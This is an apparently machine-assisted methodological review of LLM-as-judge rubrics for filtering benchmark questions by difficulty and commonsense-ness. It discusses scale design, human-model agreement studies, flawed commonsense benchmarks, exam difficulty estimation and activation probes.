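Separate scales help only if the builder keeps them separate when selecting questions. On Vaidya and colleagues' questions about diseases, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 4.80 for faithfulness and 2.27 for relevance. The filter used the mean of the three scores, so a question could still pass with a 2 for relevance, which means that most experts would find it trivial or odd.

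### How many levels?

Zhou and colleagues say that people and language models struggle to distinguish more than five levels with a single rubric, but they don't report a test of this, and their own scales have six levels if 0 counts. Flow Judge's slightly higher correlation on five-level rubrics doesn't settle the question either, because a longer scale can raise a correlation without making the judge better.

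Adding levels helps only if the judge uses them. In the dataset built by Zhao and colleagues, 51.8% of the problems were "medium", 25.7% "hard" and 11.2% "easy", leaving about 11% for the two extremes. The five labels separate the problems about as well as 3.5 equally common labels would, measured by entropy. Only 6.5% of the problems were "very hard", so a builder who wanted the hardest tenth would also need another way to choose about one in seven of the "hard" problems.

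A sensible approach is to start with as many levels as the builder can describe distinctly, then rate a few hundred questions. If nearly all of them fall into two levels, the builder should redraw the boundaries within those levels rather than extend the scale to 10, which would only add undefined levels.

### Absolute or relative wording

A level can describe the question itself or compare it with something else. Zhao and colleagues' "easy" level is relative because it covers simple factual queries with "slightly more depth", presumably than "very easy" ones. Levels that refer to an average person or an expert are also relative, and their meaning depends on whom the judge uses for comparison.

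The DeLeAn scale for time is closer to absolute. Its top level is for tasks that take more than 1,000 minutes, or roughly 16 hours. If a judge estimates the time badly, people can show the error by timing the task. Absolute wording also stays accurate for longer, because the number of steps a question takes doesn't change as models improve, while a question that is "hard for current models" may not be hard next year.

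Some properties need a reference group, though. Commonsense-ness is about what most people know, so its rubric has to mention people. The rubric can at least specify which people, such as adults who grew up in Japan.

### Reasoning before the score

Under the DeLeAn prompt, the judge must reason step by step and then finish with a fixed sentence containing the score. Wang and colleagues ask for the scores first and the rationale last, while Zhao and colleagues tell the judge not to give any explanation.

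A language model writes its reply from left to right, so a rationale can affect the score only if it comes first. A rationale written afterwards may just justify a number the model has already generated. This matters less for newer models that reason at length before they start their visible reply. The three prompts differ in too many other ways for their results to show how much the order matters. Still, asking for the reasoning first takes little extra computation and leaves a record to check.

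### Single ratings or pairs

A judge could compare two questions and say which is harder, instead of rating each one separately. This avoids defining levels and produces fewer ties, but it takes many more judgments. With 5,000 seed questions there are about 12.5 million pairs, and even an efficient sorting method needs roughly 60,000 comparisons. Judges can also favour a question because of its position in the pair, as Norman and colleagues found with answers, so a careful benchmark builder would run each comparison in both orders.

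Pairwise comparisons also don't show whether any of the questions are good enough. The most commonsense of 5,000 specialist questions may still need a specialist to answer it, so a minimum standard for commonsense-ness requires a scale. Pairwise comparisons are more useful for breaking ties. If 300 questions share the score at the cutoff and the builder needs 80 of them, comparing just those 300 is practical. Worked examples offer some of the benefit of pairwise comparisons, since the judge can compare each new question with a few fixed ones.

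### Splitting a scale into yes/no questions

Another option is to replace a scale with several yes/no questions and count the yes answers. Each question is easier to define than a level, and the answers show why a benchmark question got its score. Two experts who checked 160 of the CS-54K questions made a single pass/fail decision on each, passing it only if the paper contained the answer and the reference answer was correct and supported by the paper. Their reported agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, which corresponds to about three disagreements. But they were people judging fairly clear facts, so the figure doesn't show that a model would rate difficulty as consistently.

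The choice of rating questions matters more than their format. The six yes/no ratings that did badly in Zhou and colleagues' test asked whether a task involved, for example, summarising or technical assistance. The answers identify the type of task but help little in predicting whether a model will fail at it. Yes/no ratings probably work best for faults, such as a wrong answer key, where a single yes is enough to reject a benchmark question.

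### Rewriting the mSCoRe difficulty scale

The mSCoRe difficulty scale has several of these problems. Its levels combine how hard a question is to understand with how many steps it takes to answer, so a one-step question with confusing wording doesn't clearly fit any level. The step counts are also vague. Questions at level 3 need "several" steps, while those at levels 4 and 5 need "multiple". Level 4 allows for misleading information, which could mean a clever wrong option or a badly written question. Level 5 allows for specialised knowledge, which the commonsense-ness scale is supposed to screen out.

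Ngo and colleagues provide most of what a better scale needs in the part of their method that generates written reasoning. They define an atomic reasoning step as a single thought that can't be usefully divided, and they require each step to rule out at least one remaining option. A question with five options, as in mCSQA, can therefore have at most four steps, so the scale has four levels instead of five. The version below is an untested suggestion with invented examples.

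| Level | Fewest steps that rule out every wrong option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Which of these do people use to cut paper: scissors, a ruler, a pencil, a stapler or an eraser? |
| 2 | Two | In a power cut, what is the safest light for reading in bed: a plug-in lamp, a ceiling light, a candle, an oil lantern or a torch? |
| 3 | Three | The chocolates question below |
| 4 | Four | The chocolates question, with "under the dog's blanket" instead of "in the tumble dryer" |

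For the level 2 example, the power cut rules out the plug-in lamp and the ceiling light, and the danger of a flame near bedding rules out the candle and the lantern. The prompt would have the judge write out the shortest chain of steps, list the options each step removes, and count the steps. Each fact given in the question would count separately. The judge would also answer three yes/no questions: whether the wording is hard to follow, whether the answer needs specialist knowledge, and whether any wrong option is left. A yes to any of these would send the question for review but would not raise its level.

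The first test question comes from a prompt by Ngo and colleagues: "What is the best way to experience a live performance?" The options are to watch a play, go to the theatre, open your eyes, check showtimes or buy tickets, and the marked answer is to go to the theatre. The second question is invented. On a hot day, Ana wants to hide a box of chocolates from her brother until tomorrow. He is about to do the laundry and take out the recycling. She could put the box in the washing machine, the tumble dryer, the recycling bin or a cellar cupboard, or on a sunny windowsill.

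| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Live performance | Anything from 1 to 4 | No level; goes to review |
| Chocolates | 2 or 3 | 3 |

On the old scale, one judge could give the live performance question a 1, because going to the theatre is an obvious answer. Another could give it a 4, because watching a play seems just as good, which makes the question look misleading. On the new scale, the judge has to report watching a play as a surviving option, because no step rules it out. The chocolates question takes three steps. The laundry rules out the washing machine and the dryer, the recycling rules out the bin, and the heat rules out the windowsill. On the old scale, the choice between 2 and 3 depends on whether three easy steps count as "a couple" or "several".

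The new scale measures the length of the reasoning, which is only part of difficulty. Many people can still get a one-step question wrong if a wrong option is tempting. Judges may also add unnecessary steps to their reasoning chains, but a second judge can check for this by deleting a step and seeing whether the answer still follows. Since a carefully described scale did worse than a bare prompt in Zhou and colleagues' test, a benchmark builder should try both on a few hundred questions with known error rates before choosing one.

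## Can a model tell whether a question needs only everyday knowledge?

Whether a commonsense-ness rating is right depends on the definition of everyday knowledge, and there are at least three. Everyday knowledge could be what most people know. It could be what people also expect each other to know, so that nobody bothers to state it. Or it could be anything a person can pick up without schooling, training or a reference book. Many facts satisfy all three definitions, but many others don't. The answers below are guesses about adults in the United States, not survey results.

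| Statement | Most people know it | People expect others to know it | Takes no schooling or reference book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains are high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington, D.C. is the capital of the US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bread dough is ready to bake when a fingerprint springs back slowly | No | Only among bakers | Yes |
| Electrons are smaller than mesons | No | No | No |

The mSCoRe rubric mixes the first and last definitions. Its top level is for answers that most people should find apparent, and its bottom level is for answers that need study or expertise. The bread dough example fits neither level well, since most people don't know the answer but can learn it by baking.

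Researchers who build collections of commonsense knowledge disagree in similar ways. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) requires that most people share the knowledge and, separately, that it isn't expert knowledge. It also excludes facts about particular things, so "houses have rooms" counts but the number of rooms at Versailles doesn't. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) argues that people's experiences vary too much for any abstract criterion to work well.

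### How much of a commonsense benchmark is common sense?

In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish commonsense knowledge from "referenced" knowledge, the sort that people write down, prove or teach, by how people acquire and hold it. For example, it is commonsense that mountains are high and that people are sad at funerals, while the height of Mount Fuji and whether California allows pistols are referenced knowledge.

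Three researchers with experience in the field trained for three hours and then classified 100 questions from each of two datasets. They judged that 27% of the questions in CommonsenseQA needed referenced knowledge, with a margin of error of 9 points. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a male seahorse can give birth, the figure was 56%, with a margin of error of 10 points.

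A week later, the same people marked each question for eight features, such as whether it concerns a named place. Two features were useful in both datasets: whether people often learn the required knowledge from their own experience, and whether that knowledge rests on shared belief and observation rather than proof or convention. Simple decision trees built from the features were tested on a held-out fifth of each sample, or 20 questions. They predicted the classification correctly for 19 questions (95%) from CommonsenseQA and 17 (85%) from the other dataset.

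The share of misfits depends heavily on the definition, so two judges could reject very different numbers of questions without either being wrong. mCSQA copies the design of CommonsenseQA, so a judge applying this strict distinction might reject roughly a quarter of mCSQA's questions. A judge applying the mSCoRe rubric should reject far fewer, because a lot of referenced knowledge is very widely known.

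People also find the strict distinction hard to apply. The three annotators' labels on CommonsenseQA had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they agreed less on CommonsenseQA 2.0. A language model could hardly match one person's labels much better than the annotators matched each other's.

Do and colleagues report that three of the four models they tested scored about 4 to 7 points lower on commonsense questions than on referenced ones. But each dataset had only about 300 questions, so the standard error of each gap is around 5 points, and all the models answered the same questions. The difference could easily be due to which questions they sampled.

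### Measuring what people share

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts asked people what they believe and what they think others believe, rather than classifying knowledge by its source. Their aim, according to *Commonsensicality*, a summary by their research group, CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, was to find out whether common sense is actually common. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) later used the same data to compare people with 35 language models.

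The data cover 4,407 short English statements from sources that include news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and ConceptNet. The raters were 2,046 English-speaking US residents recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw 50 random statements and said, for each one, whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement had 23 raters on average.

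A statement's "commonsensicality" is the square root of the product of consensus and awareness. Consensus is 2 × |*d* − 0.5|, where *d* is the share of people who agree with the statement. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority is on.

Of 22 people, 19 agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", giving a consensus of 0.73. Awareness was 0.95, because 21 of them expected most others to agree. The score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or about 0.83. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" scores much lower. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, so its consensus is 0.14 and its score can't exceed 0.38, even if everyone predicted the majority correctly.

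This measure covers the first two definitions but doesn't cover the third. It also doesn't account for truth, so a false statement scores close to 1 if nearly everyone believes it and knows that others do too. That's reasonable for a study of shared belief, but the answer to a benchmark question must be correct as well as widely believed.

### How models compare with people

Nguyen and colleagues first treated each model as a survey respondent. They measured how often its own answer matched the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority, then scored it by the square root of the product of the two percentages. The models averaged 71.9%. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the human participants, but 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median.

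Models that users rated higher as chatbots did not clearly do better. Among the 24 models with a rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, the correlation between that rating and the commonsensicality score was 0.22. The uncertainty range is −0.21 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Within a model family, larger models tended to do better, by 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. Most of the models named in the paper, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, are now old, so the test would be worth repeating on current ones.

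A second analysis by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to what a filter needs, because it scores statements instead of models. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would answer yes. From this they calculated a commonsensicality score for each statement and compared it with the human score. For the best models, including Falcon-180B and Flan-T5-XXL, the correlation with human scores was 0.41 to 0.43. It was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for GPT-4o.

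For comparison, when the researchers randomly split the human raters into two halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60. This comparison may make the models look closer to people than they are, because each half had only about 11 raters per statement, whereas the models' scores were compared with the full sample of about 23. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for sample size, suggests that a perfect predictor would correlate at roughly 0.87 with the full-sample scores.

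Models also differed from people on particular types of statement. On average, people scored facts 9.4 points higher than opinions. They also scored literal statements above figures of speech, and everyday experiences above abstract rules. Flan-T5-XXL had almost the same pattern. Gemini Pro 1.0 reversed some of it, scoring figures of speech 3.7 points higher than literal statements and abstract statements 5.2 points higher than everyday ones. For example, it rated a proverb about misfortune as more commonsensical than the fact that you dry off at the end of a shower.

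Nearly all the models matched people's judgments better on statements that were facts or described the physical world than on those that used figures of speech or described social life. This is mildly reassuring for the general part of mSCoRe, which is based on ConceptNet, but less so for the social part.

### Asking a judge about "the average person"

The second survey question, about what most other people think, is quite close to a direct test of a commonsense-ness judge, because the model has to predict other people's views rather than give its own. But most models' answers to the two questions differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. A judge asked what the average person knows may therefore be reporting what is obvious to the judge itself. This isn't conclusive, since a sensible person would also expect others to agree with them on most plain statements.

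Sometimes a model's own answer differed from its prediction of other people's answers, and the prediction was wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 had a 95% probability of agreeing with the statement about experience and running a country, but gave only a 40% probability that most other people would agree.

Many models were also overconfident. They gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their statement scores bunched at the extremes while the human scores were more spread out. Nguyen and colleagues think that training models to follow instructions is a likely cause. On a three-level scale, the same overconfidence could leave the middle level nearly empty, even though benchmark builders most need help with the questions that belong there.

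Combining ratings from several models might help. A regression on the scores of all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, compared with at most 17% for any single model. But the regression's weights came from human ratings, so someone filtering a new pool of questions would have to collect some human ratings first.

People can also agree with a statement without being able to answer the corresponding question. Many might agree that "Electrons are smaller than mesons" but be unable to say which is smaller if asked. A more direct test would ask a few hundred adults seed questions, without the answer options, and compare the share who answer each one correctly with the judge's ratings.

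The survey also didn't define "other people", so each rater could imagine a different group. A rubric could name the group, for example by having raters estimate how many of 100 adults who grew up in Germany would know the answer.

### A scale for everyday knowledge alone

The DeLeAn rubrics, which Zhou and colleagues used to rate the demands of benchmark questions, include a scale for "customary everyday knowledge". They define this as what people in a society usually learn through daily life, social contact and popular media rather than through formal education. So the scale uses the third definition to decide what counts as everyday knowledge, and something like the first to set the levels. The last column approximately matches the mSCoRe levels, which run in the opposite direction.

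| DeLeAn level | Who has the knowledge | Example | Closest mSCoRe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task needs no everyday knowledge | Seeing that two objects are the same colour | No equivalent |
| 1 | Everyone in a society | A brownie is a better dessert than starter | 3 |
| 2 | Most adults | Major holidays in one's own culture | 3 |
| 3 | Socially engaged people | How shops handle returns and warranties | 3 or 2 |
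| 4 | People with extensive everyday experience | Mortgages, leases and property taxes | 2 |
| 5+ | People who know many cultures | Gift-giving taboos in different cultures | 2 or 1 |

DeLeAn's level 0 has no equivalent on the mSCoRe scale because mSCoRe measures whether everyday knowledge is enough to answer a question, while DeLeAn measures how much of it the question needs. The invented warfarin question should get a 0 from DeLeAn because everyday knowledge wouldn't help, so a builder who kept every question with a low DeLeAn score would keep that one.

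Four other DeLeAn scales rate how much knowledge a question needs from the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, and applied sciences and professions such as medicine. On these scales, level 1 is elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5+ is graduate study. A builder could approximate the top mSCoRe level by requiring a 1 or 2 for everyday knowledge and no more than a 1 on each of the other four. This takes five ratings instead of one, but it shows why a question failed.

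The boundaries are still unclear. Common road signs are an example at both level 2 of the everyday scale and level 1 of the applied sciences scale. Do and colleagues would probably call them referenced knowledge because they come from regulations, even though almost everyone who drives knows them.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with a consensus that a group of people reached through discussion. On the everyday scale, the agreement was 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.86 agreement among the people before their discussion. However, the comparison used only 50 questions, and the human consensus put nearly half of them at level 0. The questions came from mostly academic benchmarks, where it is often easy to see that a question needs no everyday knowledge, but it is harder to tell a 1 from a 3 in a pool of commonsense questions.

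Even when people and GPT-4o agree on a level, it may be wrong. Both gave a 3 to a question about which post an Estonian politician held after being foreign minister, although the accompanying passage lists the posts and the question doesn't seem to need any knowledge of shops, phones or payment methods.

The everyday scale was also the least stable of the 18. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, agreement between the old and new ratings averaged 0.92 across all the scales but was only 0.74 on this one. The order of the options can't change how widely people know something, so the ratings must partly reflect something else.

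### When people dispute the answer

A question that needs only everyday knowledge may still not have an answer that most people find obvious. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, checked 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and none of them saw another option for the same question.

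In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" is not the official answer, though it averaged 4.8 and "relieved" averaged 4.2. Knowing more about people wouldn't help anyone choose between the two.

Some of these mismatches are probably noise, because each option had only five ratings. When other people saw all the options together and chose the best, the majority matched the official answer in over 87% of cases. But Palta and colleagues read the mismatched questions and found that most were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. These problems were much rarer in an equal number of other questions. People's accuracy fell from about 93% on the unflagged questions to about 71% on the flagged ones. The average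 model's accuracy also fell, from 84% to 54% on Social IQa and from 83% to 63% on CommonsenseQA.

A judge looking only at the type of knowledge would give the Ash question a 3, while one that took "most people should find the answer apparent" literally would rate it lower. Their ratings would differ even if both made the same assessment of what people know. A separate check for a second defensible answer would distinguish the type of knowledge a question needs from ambiguity in its answer. For example, the judge could rate the plausibility of each option independently.

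Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found a different problem in HellaSwag, a popular benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending to a short text. When they removed the text and left only the endings, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average, and all ten models could still answer 18% of the questions correctly. Many of the wrong endings, written by an early language model, are odd enough to reject without the text. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the questions, and it flagged implausible wrong endings in 85% of them and more than one correct ending in 8%.

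PIQA, a two-option benchmark about physical tasks, has the same problem as HellaSwag. Removing the questions lowered one model's accuracy only from 86% to 77%. The same model dropped to chance without the questions on Winogrande, whose options are single words. So a judge could be right that a question requires only everyday knowledge, even if the models taking the test use none of that knowledge to answer it.

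HellaSwag, a well-known commonsense benchmark, also seems to mix commonsense questions with other kinds. About two thirds of the questions that Chizhov and colleagues examined come from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. Do and colleagues looked at 50 of the WikiHow questions and judged about half to be specialised or otherwise not commonsense. If that holds across the set, roughly a third of HellaSwag's questions are not commonsense questions.

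### Where a judge is likely to go wrong

A model that has read a large part of the internet may underrate how specialised a fact is. The seahorse question is a likely example. Nature writing often mentions that male seahorses carry the young, so the fact may look ordinary to a judge even though many adults have never come across it. Common knowledge can have the opposite problem, because people rarely write down things everyone knows, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Do and colleagues make the related point that people report referenced knowledge more often and more consistently than commonsense knowledge. How often a fact appears in training text could therefore be a poor guide to how many people know it.

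A partial remedy is to have the judge explain, before scoring a question, how an ordinary person would have learned the answer. Explanations such as "from a wildlife documentary" and "from opening a door" are easier to tell apart than judgments of how obvious each answer seems.

What is obvious also depends on where people live and what language they speak. Most adults in Britain could probably say what a radiator key is for, but someone who grew up in Singapore may never have touched a radiator. The Japanese words for "me" in mCSQA are an example from language. A model trained mainly on English text may treat the habits of English speakers as everyone's. The human studies don't correct for this, since Nguyen and colleagues and Palta and colleagues both used raters in the United States. Their results are a reasonable check on a benchmark for Americans, but only a weak check on the Japanese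 or Chinese questions in mSCoRe.

Everyday knowledge can vary with disability as well as culture. Suppose a question asks how you know that someone is at the door, and the answer key accepts hearing the bell but marks seeing a light flash as wrong. For many deaf people, the flashing light is the everyday answer. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) re-examine commonsense reasoning from the perspective of disability. A judge that gives the doorbell question a 3 may be right about most people, but the answer key is still unfair to the rest.

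A judge can also make the opposite error and treat an unfamiliar custom as expert knowledge. Most adults in Poland would know to bring a dinner host an odd number of flowers, because even numbers are for funerals. But a judge imagining an average person somewhere else could reasonably give a question about this custom a 1 under the social mSCoRe rubric, which lists detailed cultural protocol and insider knowledge at that level. DeLeAn also puts gift-giving customs at the top of its scale, although its example is about knowing the customs of several cultures, not just one's own.

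For a benchmark of cultural knowledge, it would make sense to ask for one rating for an adult who grew up in the culture and another for an adult who didn't. The flower question might get a 3 for the first adult and a 1 for the second. A question about whether to greet the host would get two 3s, and one about the seating plan at a state banquet would get two 1s. The flower question is the most useful kind for such a benchmark, but filtering on a single rating for "the average person" could easily remove it along with the banquet question.

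## Can a model tell how difficult a question is?

Difficulty, like commonsense-ness, depends on who is answering. A question can be hard for people and easy for models, or hard for a small model and easy for a large one. The mSCoRe difficulty scale partly describes people's experience, such as whether many would need to pause, but AI benchmark builders usually want questions that are hard for models.

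### People, weak models and strong models

Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Of the third of the questions that medical students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. The reverse was rare. Across this exam and three other sets of exam questions, more than half of the models gave a wrong answer to at most 1.3% of the third that students found easiest.

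How hard a set of questions is also depends on which model answers it. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 287 Korean multiple-choice questions about applying knowledge to a case. Aya Expanse 32B got about 24% right, roughly what guessing would achieve, while GPT-6.1 Sol got about 92%.

### Exams with known difficulty

Exam questions are a good test of difficulty ratings because examiners already know how real candidates did. Li and colleagues used four sets: 667 medical licensing questions, each answered by more than 300 students; 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests; 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, a US college admission test; and 1,385 SAT maths questions. The medical and Cambridge questions have numerical difficulty values, while the SAT questions are only labelled easy, medium or hard.

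Each model received the question, its options and the correct answer, and estimated the difficulty without any training on the students' results. Li and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and how difficult the questions were for the students. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Average | Medical | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths |
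|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| All 21 models | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The very weak models' ratings bear almost no relation to what students find hard, so some capability clearly helps. Beyond that point, more capability helps much less reliably. GPT-5's ratings had the best correlation of any model's on the medical questions and one of the worst on SAT maths, even though it answered 92% of the maths questions correctly. GPT-5 was the newest model tested but is now well behind the best ones, so its results don't show that later models rate difficulty badly, though they are a reason not to assume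 that later models rate it better.

The coarse SAT labels don't explain much of the weak correlation, because a perfect judge could still reach about 0.94 with three equally common labels.

Suppose a builder uses a model with GPT-4.1's average of 0.44 and keeps the fifth of the pool it rates most difficult. If ratings and true difficulty jointly follow a bell curve, about 41% of the questions kept would belong to the hardest fifth, compared with 20% for a random choice, and about 24% would be easier than the median question. That is a useful improvement over chance, but the builder would still need to check the questions before describing them as hard.

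The models' estimates also clustered towards the easy end of the scale, while the students' results were spread out. A benchmark builder who keeps only questions rated at least "hard" might be left with almost none.

### When the judges agree with each other

Li and colleagues found that the models' ratings matched one another better than they matched the students' results, and that the stronger models in particular converged on similar ratings. Comparing one judge with a second is therefore a poor check, because the two could agree while making the same mistakes about what people struggle with.

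It also limits how much averaging several models' ratings can help. Li and colleagues added models to the average one at a time, starting with those whose ratings had best matched the students' results. On SAT maths, the correlation rose from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66 for the best 14, then fell as they added weaker ones. On the medical questions, adding models lowered the correlation from the start. Identifying the best models requires student results, so a benchmark builder with a new pool of questions couldn't count on the same gain.

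Perhaps the models' actual mistakes would be a better guide to human difficulty than their ratings. Li and colleagues tested this with a Rasch model, a standard tool in exam design. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty, β, has a 50% chance of getting it right. The researchers treated the 21 models as test-takers and estimated β for every question from their right and wrong answers. The correlation between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for human students was 0.13 on the medical questions, 0.39 on SAT maths and about 0.3 on the two reading sets.

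Li and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes match human difficulty even less well than their ratings do. In the table, this is true when the mistakes are compared with the ratings of the better judges, but they match human difficulty about as well as the average model's ratings do. A benchmark builder can't learn much from either method about how difficult people find a question.

### Asking for a weaker student's view

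Strong models find most exam questions easy, so one remedy is to have them imagine someone who finds them hard. Li and colleagues prompted the models to take the role of a student with low, average or high proficiency, both when rating questions and when answering them.

Any single role was as likely to hurt the ratings as to help them, but averaging the ratings across prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-5 gained most among the strong models, going from 0.34 to 0.47, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.51. Li and colleagues think that averaging cancelled out noise and that the models weren't really simulating students. Averaging several ratings from the plain prompt could test this explanation.

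The answers support their view. GPT-5 scored 93.9% when playing a weak medical student and 94.6% with no assigned role. Most other changes in accuracy were also within about a point. A real weak student would do far worse, and would get particular questions wrong for particular reasons.

The prompts included little detail about weak students, and Li and colleagues note that examples of real students' errors might work better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about commonsense-ness ratings too. Asking a judge how many of 100 German adults would know something makes the question clearer, but it gives the judge no new information about German adults.

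### A second exam, with similar results

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) ran a similar test in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, using 1,031 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Ten models rated each question from 1 to 10, using up to eight prompts. Under each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and the official difficulty ranged from 0.10 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 0.37 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). GPT-4o's correlation was 0.32.

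These figures may slightly understate how well the models judge difficulty, because the models did not rate quite the same questions that Brazilian students saw. Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English by machine and replaced pictures, which appear in 38% of the questions, with written descriptions, some of which contained errors.

Every model rated the questions too easy, by an average of about 3 points for o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model), 1.8 for GPT-4o and around 1 for most of the others. This matters if the builder keeps every question rated 7 or above, because o3 would typically reject a question whose true level is 9. It doesn't affect the selection if the builder ranks the questions and keeps the top 200, provided the error is the same for every question. The builder can correct the scores by adding a constant to each, but needs some questions of known difficulty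 to find that constant.

Average error was a poor way to choose a judge. Llama had the lowest average error of the ten models, 1.40 points, because it gave nearly every question a middling score. Giving every question the exam's average difficulty would reduce the error to 1.19 points, but it would be useless for filtering because all the questions would have the same score.

The prompt often mattered as much as the model. On maths, the best average correlation was only 0.29, and it came from a prompt that had the model consider reading complexity, background knowledge, number of steps and quality of the wrong options before giving a score. Brant and colleagues also tested whether naming a country in the prompt would adapt the ratings to different groups of students, using seven countries and four models. The shifts were small and inconsistent, so naming a group in a rubric does not guarantee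 that the judge will rate for that group.

### Predicting models' mistakes

Even if a model can't predict which questions students find hard, it might still predict which ones models get wrong, which is often what a benchmark builder needs. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues tested whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it later got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67.

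In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) had a large Mistral model rate about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic benchmark, on a scale from high school to postgraduate level. The ratings predicted the errors of two other models no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. The scale is a likely cause. A question about an obscure fact belongs at postgraduate level because few people have studied it, but a model trained on the textbook may answer it easily.

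Zhou and colleagues got 0.729 from GPT-4o's bare difficulty ratings, which is much better even allowing for the help of a trained predictor. But their questions came from 20 benchmarks, and it's easier to tell a simple question from an olympiad problem than to rank two questions from the same source. A filter usually has to work within one pool of questions, so the lower figures seem more relevant.

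In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate, among other things, how much effort the task had taken, how able they were to do it, and how confident they were in the answer. In most cases, ratings of effort and ability predicted failure at least as well as confidence. On the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8 for open ones. Effort predicted failure best on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mainly need recall.

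The model gave these ratings after it had answered, so they are of little use to a benchmark builder with an answer key, who can more simply check whether the answer is right. In a smaller experiment that is closer to filtering, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models look at a hard question and decide whether to attempt it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer every question, 32% of the questions it chose to answer, and 39% of those it chose after first considering the effort required. Considering effort made no real difference for Llama 3.3 70B. So some models have a modest ability to predict which questions they will fail.

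Effort ratings also fell as models got larger, which makes sense if the ratings reflect the abilities of the model giving them. A benchmark builder may therefore learn something from them about how hard a question is for that model, but shouldn't treat them as estimates of how hard it is for people or other models.

### Difficulty in a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, contain much more information about difficulty than its written ratings do. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, showed this with linear probes. A linear probe predicts difficulty from a weighted sum of activations, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w is a list of weights fitted to examples of known difficulty, and b is a constant.

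The labelled questions came from Easy2Hard-Bench, a 2024 collection that rates the difficulty of questions from several older sets. Its labels for AMC mathematics competitions and Codeforces programming problems are based on human results. Its labels for GSM8K (school maths problems) and Winogrande (commonsense questions) are based on models' results, so a benchmark builder shouldn't treat the Winogrande labels as evidence of how difficult people find the questions.

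Lugoloobi and Russell sampled 500 questions each from AMC and GSM8K and trained probes on up to 60 models. They fitted each probe on 80% of the questions, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this until every question had been in a test group. The best rank correlation was 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. These figures are slightly too high because they tried many positions inside each model and reported the best. But the AMC correlation is so far above any in the exam studies that this selection can't be the main reason for the gap.

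They argue that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. That may be right, but AMC and GSM8K differ in more than the source of their labels. GSM8K problems are all fairly similar, which makes them harder to rank wherever the labels come from.

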